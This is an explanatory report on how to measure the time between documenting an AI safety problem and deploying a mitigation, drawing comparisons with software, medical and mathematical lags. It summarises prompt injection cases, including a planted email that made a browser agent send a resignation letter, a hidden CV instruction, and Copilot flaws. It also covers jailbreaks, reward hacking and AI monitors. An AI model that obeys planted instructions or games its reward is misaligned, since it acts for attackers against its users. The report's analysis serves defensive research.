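# How long AI safety problems take to fix, and how to measure it

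## What a fix time is and why it is worth measuring

The fix time, or lag, of an AI safety problem is the time between its first documentation and the first mitigation that developers can deploy. Researchers have measured comparable lags for software flaws and medical discoveries, but nobody appears to have published a figure for AI safety problems as a group. Anyone who wants one has to build it from the histories of individual problems, and two careful people can get very different figures from the same history.

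### What counts as an AI safety problem

A fix time applies to a safety problem, which is a repeatable weakness in an AI system that can lead to harm and that a developer could in principle remove or reduce. This is narrower than a risk, which is a harm that may happen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) into malicious use, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from invented facts to systems that nobody controls any longer; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. A shrinking market for junior writers may be a serious harm, but no engineer can fix it, so it has no fix time.

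Research agendas can also be too broad to have a fix time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a roadmap for machine learning (ML, the training of systems on data), has four headings: robustness (systems withstand hazards), monitoring (people can identify hazards), alignment (steering systems), and systemic safety (hazards in deployment). An area like robustness will have no clear completion date, but individual weaknesses do have dates, and researchers have followed three of them closely.

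An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda that a classifier mistakes for something else, and dates the first observation of the effect to 2013.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting an AI model to give harmful help that its safeguards should block. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested.

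Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

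### The stages between a problem and its fix

Fix time is the time from when someone documents a problem to when a developer has a deployable mitigation for it. A problem is documented when a record of it meets a stated rule, for instance a public demonstration that others could repeat. A mitigation is deployable when it reduces the problem below a stated level in a system people use, with trade-offs the developer would accept. Researchers may propose a remedy that works in their own tests long before a developer reaches that point. Fix time excludes the period before the problem is documented and the time the mitigation takes to spread to other systems that need it.

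A candidate remedy can be further from deployment than it seems. Adversarial images have had candidate remedies for years, most of them versions of adversarial training, which adds doctored images to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, the most robust classifier names 93.6% of untouched images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary one. The robust classifier's score falls to 75.28% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Bunzel reckons that a company might accept a loss of two percentage points in exchange for protection but reject a loss of ten as unworkable. The loss here is 5.9 points, and the classifier still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong. Whether it counts as a deployable mitigation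 depends on how much protection the definition requires and how much accuracy loss it allows.

Adoption can be slow too. SQL injection is an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web page runs as a command on the site's database. Parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text apart from the commands, stop it completely. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to get better defaults.

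Suppose a certain kind of question makes chatbots reveal parts of other users' conversations. The table uses made-up dates for this problem to show how much the choice of stages matters.

| Invented date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | A company releases the first chatbot with the weakness | Exists |
| March 2021 | A user complains on a forum about strange replies | Noticed |
| May 2022 | Researchers publish a demonstration that others can repeat | Documented |
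| January 2023 | A laboratory publishes a remedy that works in its own tests | Candidate remedy |
| September 2024 | A developer ships a remedy cheap enough to leave switched on | Deployable mitigation |
| January 2026 | Nearly all the chatbots that need the remedy have it | Adopted |

Different start and end points give different, equally correct figures for the same problem. A researcher who wanted to show how fast the field moves could count from the published demonstration to the first remedy that worked in a laboratory, and report a lag of eight months. A regulator who wanted to know how long the public had been exposed would count from the first release to the end of adoption, and report six years. Fix time runs from documentation to deployable mitigation, which in this case took two years and four months.

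Studies of real lags differ in which period they measure. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, separates the time before someone notices a flaw from the time during which an attacker could use it. The second period starts when the developers release the faulty code and ends only when an affected user installs the patch. Many users never update, so measuring only to the patch's release date gives a minimum.

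The same difficulty arises in medicine, where researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked at where the figure came from and found three estimates of 17 years that measured different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the third followed chains of citations from paper to paper. Because the estimates had such different endpoints, their agreement does little to confirm the figure.

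### Problems that nobody has fixed yet

Even when the stages are agreed, some problems have no end date. Suppose researchers documented ten problems on the same day five years ago. Developers have fixed six of them, after 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 24 months. Those six average 12 months, so someone who looked only at fixed problems would report a fix time of one year. The other four are still open after 60 months. Even if developers fixed all four tomorrow, the average over the ten would be about 31 months, and it will be higher if the four stay open longer.

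Statisticians call the four open problems right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the fix came, so only a minimum fix time is known. Knowing that a problem was still open after 60 months tells us something about how hard it is, and leaving such problems out biases the estimate towards the easy cases. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, keeps flaws that had no fix when the study ended and treats them as right-censored.

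Such studies use survival analysis, which deals with the time until an event happens. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives two examples of such events, the failure of a machine part and the repair of a software flaw. (A CVE is a publicly listed software vulnerability with its own identifier.) A problem "survives" until someone fixes it, so shorter survival is better.

A survival curve gives the share of problems still unfixed at each age. For the ten invented problems, it starts at 100%, drops to 90% at four months, reaches 50% at 18 months and 40% at 24 months, and then stays flat until observation ends at month 60. The half-life is the age by which developers have fixed half of the problems, here 18 months. One can read it off the curve without waiting for the last fix. If developers had fixed only four of the ten, the curve would have stayed above 50%, and we would know only that the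 half-life is longer than five years.

The flat stretch after month 24 may mean that four hard fixes are still on their way, or that some will never come. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. If even one problem in a group is never fixed, the group has no finite average fix time, though it can still have a half-life. In real lists, unlike the invented one, researchers document problems in different years, so the open ones differ in age. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which both software studies use, is the standard way to draw the curve in that case.

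### Why anyone wants the number

If developers make AI systems more capable faster than they fix the problems in them, the unfixed problems pass into the stronger systems, where they can do more damage. Prompt injection got its name in 2022. About three years later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a successful attack in a test on Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send mail for its user. An AI model that OpenAI had trained to find such attacks planted an email with hidden instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. A model that can only write text could have misled its reader by obeying the planted instructions, but it could not have sent the letter.

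AI capabilities are advancing quickly. AISI wrote in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. At a hypothetical pace of one doubling every six months, an eight-month lag would span a little more than one doubling, and a six-year lag would span twelve.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses "control lag" for the case where the interval between consequential changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time people need to assess each change and respond. The paper notes that a short interval does not prove that safeguards fail or that the gap between capability and control widens, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. Fix times may also shrink as models improve. OpenAI argues that its automated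 attacker becomes more capable along with the models it is built on, helping the company find and fix weaknesses sooner. Although this is a developer's hope about its own product, it is a fair reason not to assume that past fix times will hold.

Fix times also matter for proposals to slow AI down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that slower scaling gives people more time to reduce a technology's harms, through new institutions or through technical work such as safety research. Whether a delay is long enough depends on how long that work takes. A six-month pause covers three quarters of an eight-month fix but only one twelfth of a six-year one. Fix times matter for decisions to wait, too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work and acting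 late may leave people exposed. If work on a remedy starts only once the evidence is conclusive, people may remain exposed for the length of the wait plus the fix time.

### The four decisions behind an estimate

Every estimate of fix time depends on four decisions: which problems to include, which event starts the clock, which event stops it, and how to treat problems that are still open.

Whoever compiles the list has to decide whether an entry is a whole class of weakness or one instance of it. OpenAI shipped an update to Atlas after its own testing turned up a new group of prompt injection attacks. In its post about the update, it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". A list of instances would record the update as a quick success, while a list of classes would still show prompt injection as an open problem.

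Anyone estimating a fix time needs a rule for what counts as documenting the problem, because that sets the start date. A forum complaint and a published demonstration may be more than a year apart, as they are in the hypothetical chatbot case, and starting from the later one gives a shorter fix time.

The end of a fix time is harder to define, because remedies often work only partly. AISI reports that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but that its testers still got through every system. The problem could count as fixed for that category of request if a mitigation only has to greatly increase the effort an attack takes, but not if it has to stop skilled attackers.

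An estimate of fix times can leave out open problems, count them as fixed on the day of counting, or treat them as right-censored, meaning that they take at least as long to fix as they have been open so far. Only right-censoring uses what is known without adding something false. The choice matters a lot in AI safety, where the best-known problems may have no end date. Under a strict rule for when a problem ends, adversarial images are recorded as "more than twelve years" and prompt injection, at the date of OpenAI's post, as "about three years or more".

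## Fix times already measured in software, medicine and mathematics

Fix times measured in other fields range from about a month to more than a century. Some of that spread reflects difficulty, since a mathematical proof is harder to produce than a software patch. Some comes from when each researcher started and stopped the clock, and whether they counted cases without a fix. One 2026 study of software security flaws gave a typical fix time of three to four months and another gave more than five years, mostly because they started counting from different events.

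### Software flaws, timed from the report

When someone finds a security flaw in a product, the usual practice is to tell the maker privately and allow a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, leaves dated records. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used those of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that allows 120 days. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper. Three of its authors work at NIST, the US standards agency, and it has not yet gone through peer review.)

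They sampled 1,417 of the programme's 14,738 advisories (public notices about a flaw), spread over the quarters in which the advisories came out. They counted the days from report to release for the flaws that makers had fixed. The yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026.

The flat trend is surprising, because by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help, and the number of published vulnerabilities rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Lbath and colleagues think defenders may have handled the extra findings at the same pace, but they add that the records are not yet enough to tell. The most recent quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, though its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with finding the flaw.

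The main flaw is that the medians cover only fixed cases. If a hypothetical company received 100 reports one year and 200 the next, and each year fixed the 50 easiest in about 100 days, the median fix time would stay at 100 days while the unfixed share rose from half to three quarters. Sampling by release date also adds a delay, because a flood of reports in late 2026 can affect the medians only once the fixes come out. The 120-day limit probably matters too, since a median just below a deadline may reflect the deadline as much as the difficulty of the work. Nobody can meet a deadline for fixing a problem that has no known remedy, such as prompt injection.

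Lbath and colleagues took a second series of fix times from the public bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. This gap does not show that AI speeds up repair, because the AI-found flaws may have been easier to fix or reported with better evidence.

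The same paper gives the share of reports that ended in a fix, which the medians leave out. The programmes fall into three groups. OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source programs with malformed input, is part of the software owners' workflow. Curated programmes send outside maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) a limited number of selected reports, while bulk programmes send them large numbers.

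| Programme | Type | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Owner's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
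| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

A median over the 464 fixed reports in the Anthropic row would describe only a quarter of the cases and would leave the half-life of the whole set unknown. Poor AI-written reports cannot fully explain why such a low share of bulk reports is fixed, because the share is also only 26% for syzbot, which predates the use of language models in this work. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of the flaws, so the way of reporting may not be what causes the differences in fix rates. The shares without a 90-day limit are also running totals, and some of the open reports may be recent ones that maintainers will still fix.

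A released fix may not end the problem. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Users also have to install the fix. Silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates, and in large companies a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Attackers had also been using previously unknown flaws for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed them. A figure of about 100 days from report to release leaves out all of this time.

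### Software flaws, timed from their introduction

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have had their own process for numbering security flaws since February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* covers 6,464 flaws numbered this way. The developers maintain several long-term versions of the kernel, or branches, at once, and a flaw may need a separate fix in each, so the researchers counted a flaw once for each version in which it appeared. This gave 32,857 observations with usable dates.

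Fix time here runs from the commit (a recorded change to the code) that introduced the flaw to the earliest fix in the branch. The median is 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years. Over 89% of the fixes came after more than a year, and 1.4% came within a month.

The repair is usually quick. Three quarters of the fixes change no more than nine lines, and developers typically write, review and merge a patch within hours or days of confirming a security flaw. Most of the 5.4 years must therefore be time before anyone noticed the flaw, plus some delay in carrying fixes over to older branches. The fix time of an AI safety problem doesn't include the time before anyone notices the problem, so the kernel median is a poor guide to AI safety fix times.

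The researchers measured from a flaw's introduction because developers often assign a kernel flaw its number late, sometimes after the fix, which makes the date of the public record unreliable. They accepted that this makes their results harder to compare with studies that start from disclosure. The same paper cites an older analysis of 14,000 vulnerabilities from 1996 to 2006, in which between 55% and 85% of patches were available on the day of disclosure or within 30 days. *The Secret Life of CVEs* gives a median of 34 days for fixes in another collection of software, about one fifty-eighth of the kernel figure.

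The start dates are also approximate. The kernel's developers moved to a new system for storing code in April 2005 without importing the earlier history. Many flaws are dated to that import, although the faulty code may be older. The longest lifetime in every branch is 7,396 days, about the time from the import to the end of the study. The data also include only flaws with both an introduction date and a fix date, so unfixed flaws are left out, even though the method can include them.

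The choice of start point affects how to interpret two of the paper's findings. The first is that newer branches get fixes sooner, with a median of 1,112 days in branch 6.12 and 2,677 days in branch 5.4. Maintainers do find it harder to adapt fixes to old code. But an old branch mostly contains code from before its release, so a flaw found there today has usually existed longer, which may explain part of the difference.

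The second finding is that severity made almost no difference. Flaws rated "critical" had a median lag of 2,115 days, against 1,562 for those rated "low". These figures don't show whether people fix dangerous problems faster, in software or in AI, because most of the lag passed before anyone knew about the flaw. A test of that would have to measure the time from when the flaw was reported.

### Medicine

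Medical researchers have studied lags for longer than software researchers but agree less on what to measure. The 2011 review that traced the 17-year figure to three different measurements searched for every paper that quantified a delay in health research. It found 23, few of them comparable. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others the time from publication to an official guideline. Only one measured the time until use in practice, the closest medical equivalent of adoption.

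The measured time to develop a drug depends heavily on the starting point. A study of US drugs from the 1980s and 1990s put the time from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval at 7.5 years. Another study, which counted from the scientific discovery that made each drug possible, put the time to market at about 28 years, with a range from 11 to 67.

Averages also hide wide ranges. One of the 17-year estimates came from adding up separate studies of successive phases. One phase had a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. In one study, the median time from publication to a UK guideline was 8 years, but individual cases ranged from 0 to 49. A later study put the same kind of lag at about 9 years in mental health and 13 in cardiovascular disease.

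The time a study takes to be published can also depend on its result. Clinical trials with positive results took four to five years to reach publication, while those with negative or null results took six to eight. Anyone who relied only on the early publications would have overestimated how often trials succeed.

The fact that doctors use a treatment doesn't prove that it works, either. For 25 years, doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a precaution without evidence that it helped. Clot-dissolving drugs, which did have evidence behind them, became a standard recommendation six years after a review of that evidence. Measuring fix time only until a fix comes into use would count lidocaine as a success.

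These disagreements affect estimates of the financial return on research. The estimated return on British cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005 included 9% a year from better health, assuming a 17-year lag. That part would be 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

British researchers later tried to do better by following seven interventions in cardiovascular disease and mental health from the first research to use in patients. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible milestones to 11, looking for ones that had a clear date, were important to the lag and could be found in generally available records. The main clock started when someone clearly defined an intervention and chose it for testing. Even so, they had to give measures against smoking two start points, the first evidence that smoking harms health and the first evidence on passive smoking.

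The researchers also had to account for overlapping phases. In screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous swellings of the body's main artery), an early study of patients ran from 1984 to 1991, but the first large randomised trial began in 1989, before the early study had reported. The researchers counted the first phase as five years, not seven, to avoid counting the two overlapping years twice.

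Most of the seven cases took longer than 17 years, partly because the researchers counted from an earlier starting point. They warned against generalising from so few cases. They had also chosen topics where they expected to make progress, and all seven had led to an intervention. The set therefore excludes research that led to no intervention, much as the software medians exclude unfixed flaws.

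### Mathematics

Open problems in mathematics have clearer dates than those in medicine, because a conjecture is stated in a particular year and proved or disproved in another. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was stated and, if it had been settled, when that happened. It updated the list in 2020.

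AI Impacts included the unsolved conjectures when it drew a Kaplan-Meier survival curve. The curve fits an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, which means about 94% of conjectures would still be open after 10 years, 74% after 50 and half after 117.

An exponential curve also means that the hazard, the rate at which open problems get solved, is the same at every age. Here it is about 0.6% a year. A conjecture open for a century would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed last year. The average time to a solution would be about 169 years, well above the half-life, because a few conjectures stay open for a very long time. If AI safety problems behaved like this, we couldn't use a problem's age to estimate how close it was to a solution.

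The number may be unreliable. Bergal points out that the list contains conjectures people remember, which can bias the result in either direction. Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if they were solved, which would make solution times look too short. Very hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make solution times look too long. The fit also leaves out the last point on the curve, where the share still open drops to zero at 750 years, because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero. Bergal thinks this point seems to fit reasonably well anyway. The data end in 2020, before AI systems had much part in research mathematics.

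Bergal suggests the figure as a starting guess for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. Some do, such as the question of what a system's training guarantees about its behaviour. Jailbreaks are different because developers can reduce them gradually without a theorem, and a partial fix, unlike a partial proof, may be worth deploying. Solving a mathematical problem also involves no step like turning a laboratory fix into a deployable one, because users don't have to install a proof.

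### AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI safety problems. *Safety timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong about forecasting how long it will take to make AI safe, similarly concluded that no one seemed to have explicitly forecast or evaluated such timelines.

The closest measurement found for AI is a preliminary index by Failure First of ten failures and how long governments and standards bodies took to respond to each. The longest confirmed lag was 3,362 days, for adversarial images. Failure First says ten events are too few for statistical conclusions. The index also measures the time to a guideline or law, which is a different end point from a working mitigation.

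*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same kind. MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools, came out in November 2024 with no way to check who was connecting. The developers added a login standard in March 2025, four months after release. The first study of "tool poisoning", an attack through the tools a model uses, appeared in April 2025, and the first government framework for AI agents followed in January 2026. The paper reports a 14-month gap between deployment and governance. Tool poisoning is a separate problem from the missing login, and a login does not obviously solve it.

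Researchers have also timed ordinary software flaws, rather than model weaknesses, in the software around language models. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examines the outside code packages this software relies on, and distinguishes the dates on which a flaw was introduced, disclosed and fixed. It sorts flaws into those with a fix after disclosure, those with a fix before disclosure and those with no fix. Measuring from disclosure gives flaws in the second group a negative fix time.

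AI companies may one day produce similar figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that they measure how long their staff take to review and adequately mitigate an issue once an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. They would separately report the flags that AI agents resolve without human review. An increase in staff response time would be a warning that reviewers can no longer keep up. Like report-to-fix times in software, this measure would show how long single incidents take to handle, not how long it takes to fix the general weakness behind them.

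### Stating the start and the end

The measured lags are easier to compare when the events at both ends stand beside the number.

| What was timed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases without an end | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative flaws | Report to the maker | Release | Left out | 96 to 119 days |
| Linux kernel flaws | Faulty code enters | First fix in the branch | Left out | 5.4 years |
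| US drugs, clinical stage | Testing begins | Marketing approval | Left out | 7.5 years |
| US drugs, full history | Enabling discovery | Drug on the market | Left out | About 28 years |
| Mathematical conjectures | Conjecture proposed | Proof or disproof | Included | 117 years |

Only the last row includes unsolved cases, so anyone who uses the software medians to predict how long an AI safety problem will last is assuming that it will be fixed.

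Another person should be able to date both events from the same records. The 7% of security fixes that left part of the flaw in place are a reason to require a test of each fix before stopping the clock.

It also helps to measure from the date the question calls for, even if another is easier to find. The kernel researchers measured from the introduction of the flaw because their disclosure dates were poor, and they said so, which lets readers judge what the 5.4 years include. If the right date is unavailable, researchers should state which date they used and whether it lengthens or shortens the result. Lags for successive stages should be added together only if they come from the same problems and any overlap has been removed.

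A statement that meets these conditions can still be short. With invented numbers, it might read: "Of 40 problems publicly demonstrated at least five years ago, half had a mitigation that passed the stated test in a released product within 30 months of the demonstration, and 15 are still open." A reader who disagrees with the test or start date can see where to change it, and can work out from the 15 open problems how much the result might still change.

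## Drawing up the list of problems, and what the list leaves out

The choice of which problems to include, made before any are dated, can change an estimate of fix times by years. That choice depends on what the compiler counts as one problem and where they look for entries.

### What counts as one problem

Security flaws in AI products are fairly easy to date, because the person who finds one usually reports it to the company on a known day. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* and heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* both report that Microsoft took about five months to resolve it. Information Security Buzz dates the fix to May,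 which would make it about four months.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, publishes timelines of his reports to AI companies on his blog, Embrace The Red. According to the post *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he reported a different Copilot flaw on 16 October 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 12 November, began rolling out a fix on 25 February 2026 and closed the case on 5 March, 140 days after the report.

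Other cases went much faster or slower. The makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model, patched a flaw one day after Aim's researchers reported it, according to CyberScoop. The security firm Varonis reported another Copilot flaw in December, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August of the next year, according to PC Gamer. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger writes that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged his report within days but then did not answer his questions about a fix for more than 120 days. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* describes the same silence from the makers of Windsurf, another coding tool.

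| Product | Reported | Fixed | Fix time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 1 day |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | May or June 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Rehberger) | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| Copilot (Varonis) | December | 18 August of the next year | About 8 months |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | No answer | Apparently over 120 days |
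| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | No answer | Not known |

At least five of these six flaws are instances of prompt injection. When the EchoLeak fix came out, Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described the flaw as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), a post on Rehberger's reports, dates discussion of this class of flaw to September 2022. Rehberger wrote in 2026 that prompt injection still has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time. Companies closed four of the six flaws within about eight months, but the class as a whole had been open for more than three and a half years.

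In August 2025 Rehberger published a report almost every day. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on about fifteen products, most of them about prompt injection. Someone could count these as 29 problems, as fifteen, or as one. A list of 29 would include some very short fix times, since Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) records that many companies fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. A list of one would give only a minimum fix time, because that problem is still open.

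The longer list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the 29 posts concern Windsurf and their fix times depend on the habits of one company. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* had a similar difficulty, with about five rows per flaw. It calculated its margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole flaws instead of single rows, so that a flaw with many rows did not count as many independent cases.

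Whoever draws up the list also chooses how broadly to define each problem. In 2023 Rehberger told Microsoft about a way its chatbot could leak a user's data. Microsoft was the first company to address the weakness, and many others followed. The flaw he reported in October 2025 leaked data by a different route. The problem can be recorded as fixed if the list defines it as the 2023 route, but it is still open if the list defines it as data leaks through prompt injection.

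Some groupings are too broad to be useful. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a set of incidents all happened because developers test AI systems with an ordinary adult user in mind. In one, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and in another, a finance employee sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with faked colleagues. The employee was a working adult, so tests designed around children would not have helped.

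A reasonable rule is to put two weaknesses in the same class only if one remedy could plausibly reduce both. A list of instances suits a forecast of how quickly a company will fix a reported flaw, but anyone asking how long a general weakness will last should list classes. The instances should then go in a separate table, because a new one can show that a class is still unresolved.

### Lists published in advance

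The safest source is a list published before anyone knew how the problems would turn out, because its compilers could not have favoured problems that were fixed quickly. A researcher can follow every entry, solved or not, from the list's publication to the present, as medical researchers follow a group of patients, called a cohort, from a common date.

Research agendas can serve as cohorts of problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, names five, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward in a way its designers did not intend. Five problems are too few for a useful survival curve, but there are ten years of follow-up on them. The headings of the 2021 roadmap for ML safety are too broad to follow up, so someone would have to pick out narrower weaknesses from its text, ideally without knowing which ones developers later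 fixed.

An agenda leaves out problems that nobody had noticed when it was written. Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2021 roadmap could list prompt injection by name, for instance. Agendas also tend to leave out problems with quick fixes, since their authors are looking for work that needs years of research. Some entries are already old when they join the list. Researchers had known about adversarial images for eight years by 2021, and a problem that old is on an agenda only because nobody had solved it. This is called late entry, and a later section explains how to correct for it.

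Future researchers can use lists published this year as cohorts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They revised a 2025 edition to reflect the past year's events, such as the spread of AI agents, and gave more weight to preparing society for failures and misuse. A cohort drawn from the 2026 edition alone would contain only the problems that seemed pressing in 2026, so it should also include the 2025 entries, including any that the contributors later dropped.

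Some entries on the Singapore list mainly need wider adoption of existing remedies. The contributors consider the science on child sexual abuse material and similar image-based abuse comparatively mature. They see the main challenges as standardisation, adoption, and making safeguards hard to remove from a model. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The time needed to find a fix may already be over for some of these problems, even though the harm continues.

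*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the University of Oxford, lists unresolved questions about how organisations should manage the risks of advanced AI. It sorts them by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but fail to do it. In the last category, for example, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, though doing so requires no new invention. The paper also counts as problems some persistent challenges that people will always have to manage, and those can have no fix date.

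Ziosi and colleagues caution against reading too much into the number of open problems in an area. Many problems are on their list because an area has advanced far enough to reveal them, and an area with few entries may still be poorly understood. The share of listed problems that developers have solved is therefore a poor measure of an area's progress.

### Lists gathered in hindsight

A list compiled after the event can include problems that nobody foresaw. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third yearly review of its kind, covers a year of papers and forum posts on alignment and organises some 800 links. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and also track approaches that did not work out.

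The compilers admit that their review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A weakness that nobody knows how to study would be missing from the review, and it would probably have had a long fix time. They also exclude misuse and rely only on public information. Since they organise the review by research approach, anyone who wants a list of problems has to work out which problems each approach addresses.

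The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared 874 of its entries with software developers' worries. A list of problems built from these entries covers weaknesses that mattered outside a laboratory, but leaves out those that researchers have only demonstrated in tests and dangers that people expect from future systems. One weakness can also cause many incidents. An incident report may describe the harm without recording when a developer removed the cause, so a researcher would have to find that date elsewhere.

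Changes in the number of incidents are also hard to interpret. Williams and Scurrell cite counts from the yearly Stanford AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. Part of the rise may come from people reporting a larger share of incidents than before.

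| Source of the list | What it includes | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda, followed forward | Problems known at the time, solved or not | Quick fixes; problems nobody had noticed |
| Yearly review | Unforeseen problems; approaches that failed | Problems nobody can study yet; private findings |
| Incident database | Weaknesses that caused harm in use | Weaknesses seen only in tests; unreported harm |
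| Record of fixes | Repairs with clear dates | Everything still unfixed |

Researchers can combine these sources if they label each entry with its origin. They can then check whether the estimate changes when they remove one source. A large change would mean that the estimate depends heavily on how that source selects its problems.

### Problems that never reach the list

Developers fix some problems before anyone writes them up. Suppose a developer notices during testing that a model gives out people's home addresses, adjusts the training, and releases the model a week later without mentioning the problem. Leaving such cases off the list makes it look as if developers take longer to fix a problem, once they notice it, than they really do. It doesn't affect forecasts of how long publicly documented problems will last, because those forecasts don't cover silent fixes.

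Hard problems are also easier to remember. Adversarial images are still well known partly because nobody has solved them, while few people would now recall a weakness that someone fixed in 2017. If experts list AI safety problems from memory, the resulting fix times will therefore probably be too long. But people can also remember solved problems better, as may have happened with the conjectures from Wikipedia.

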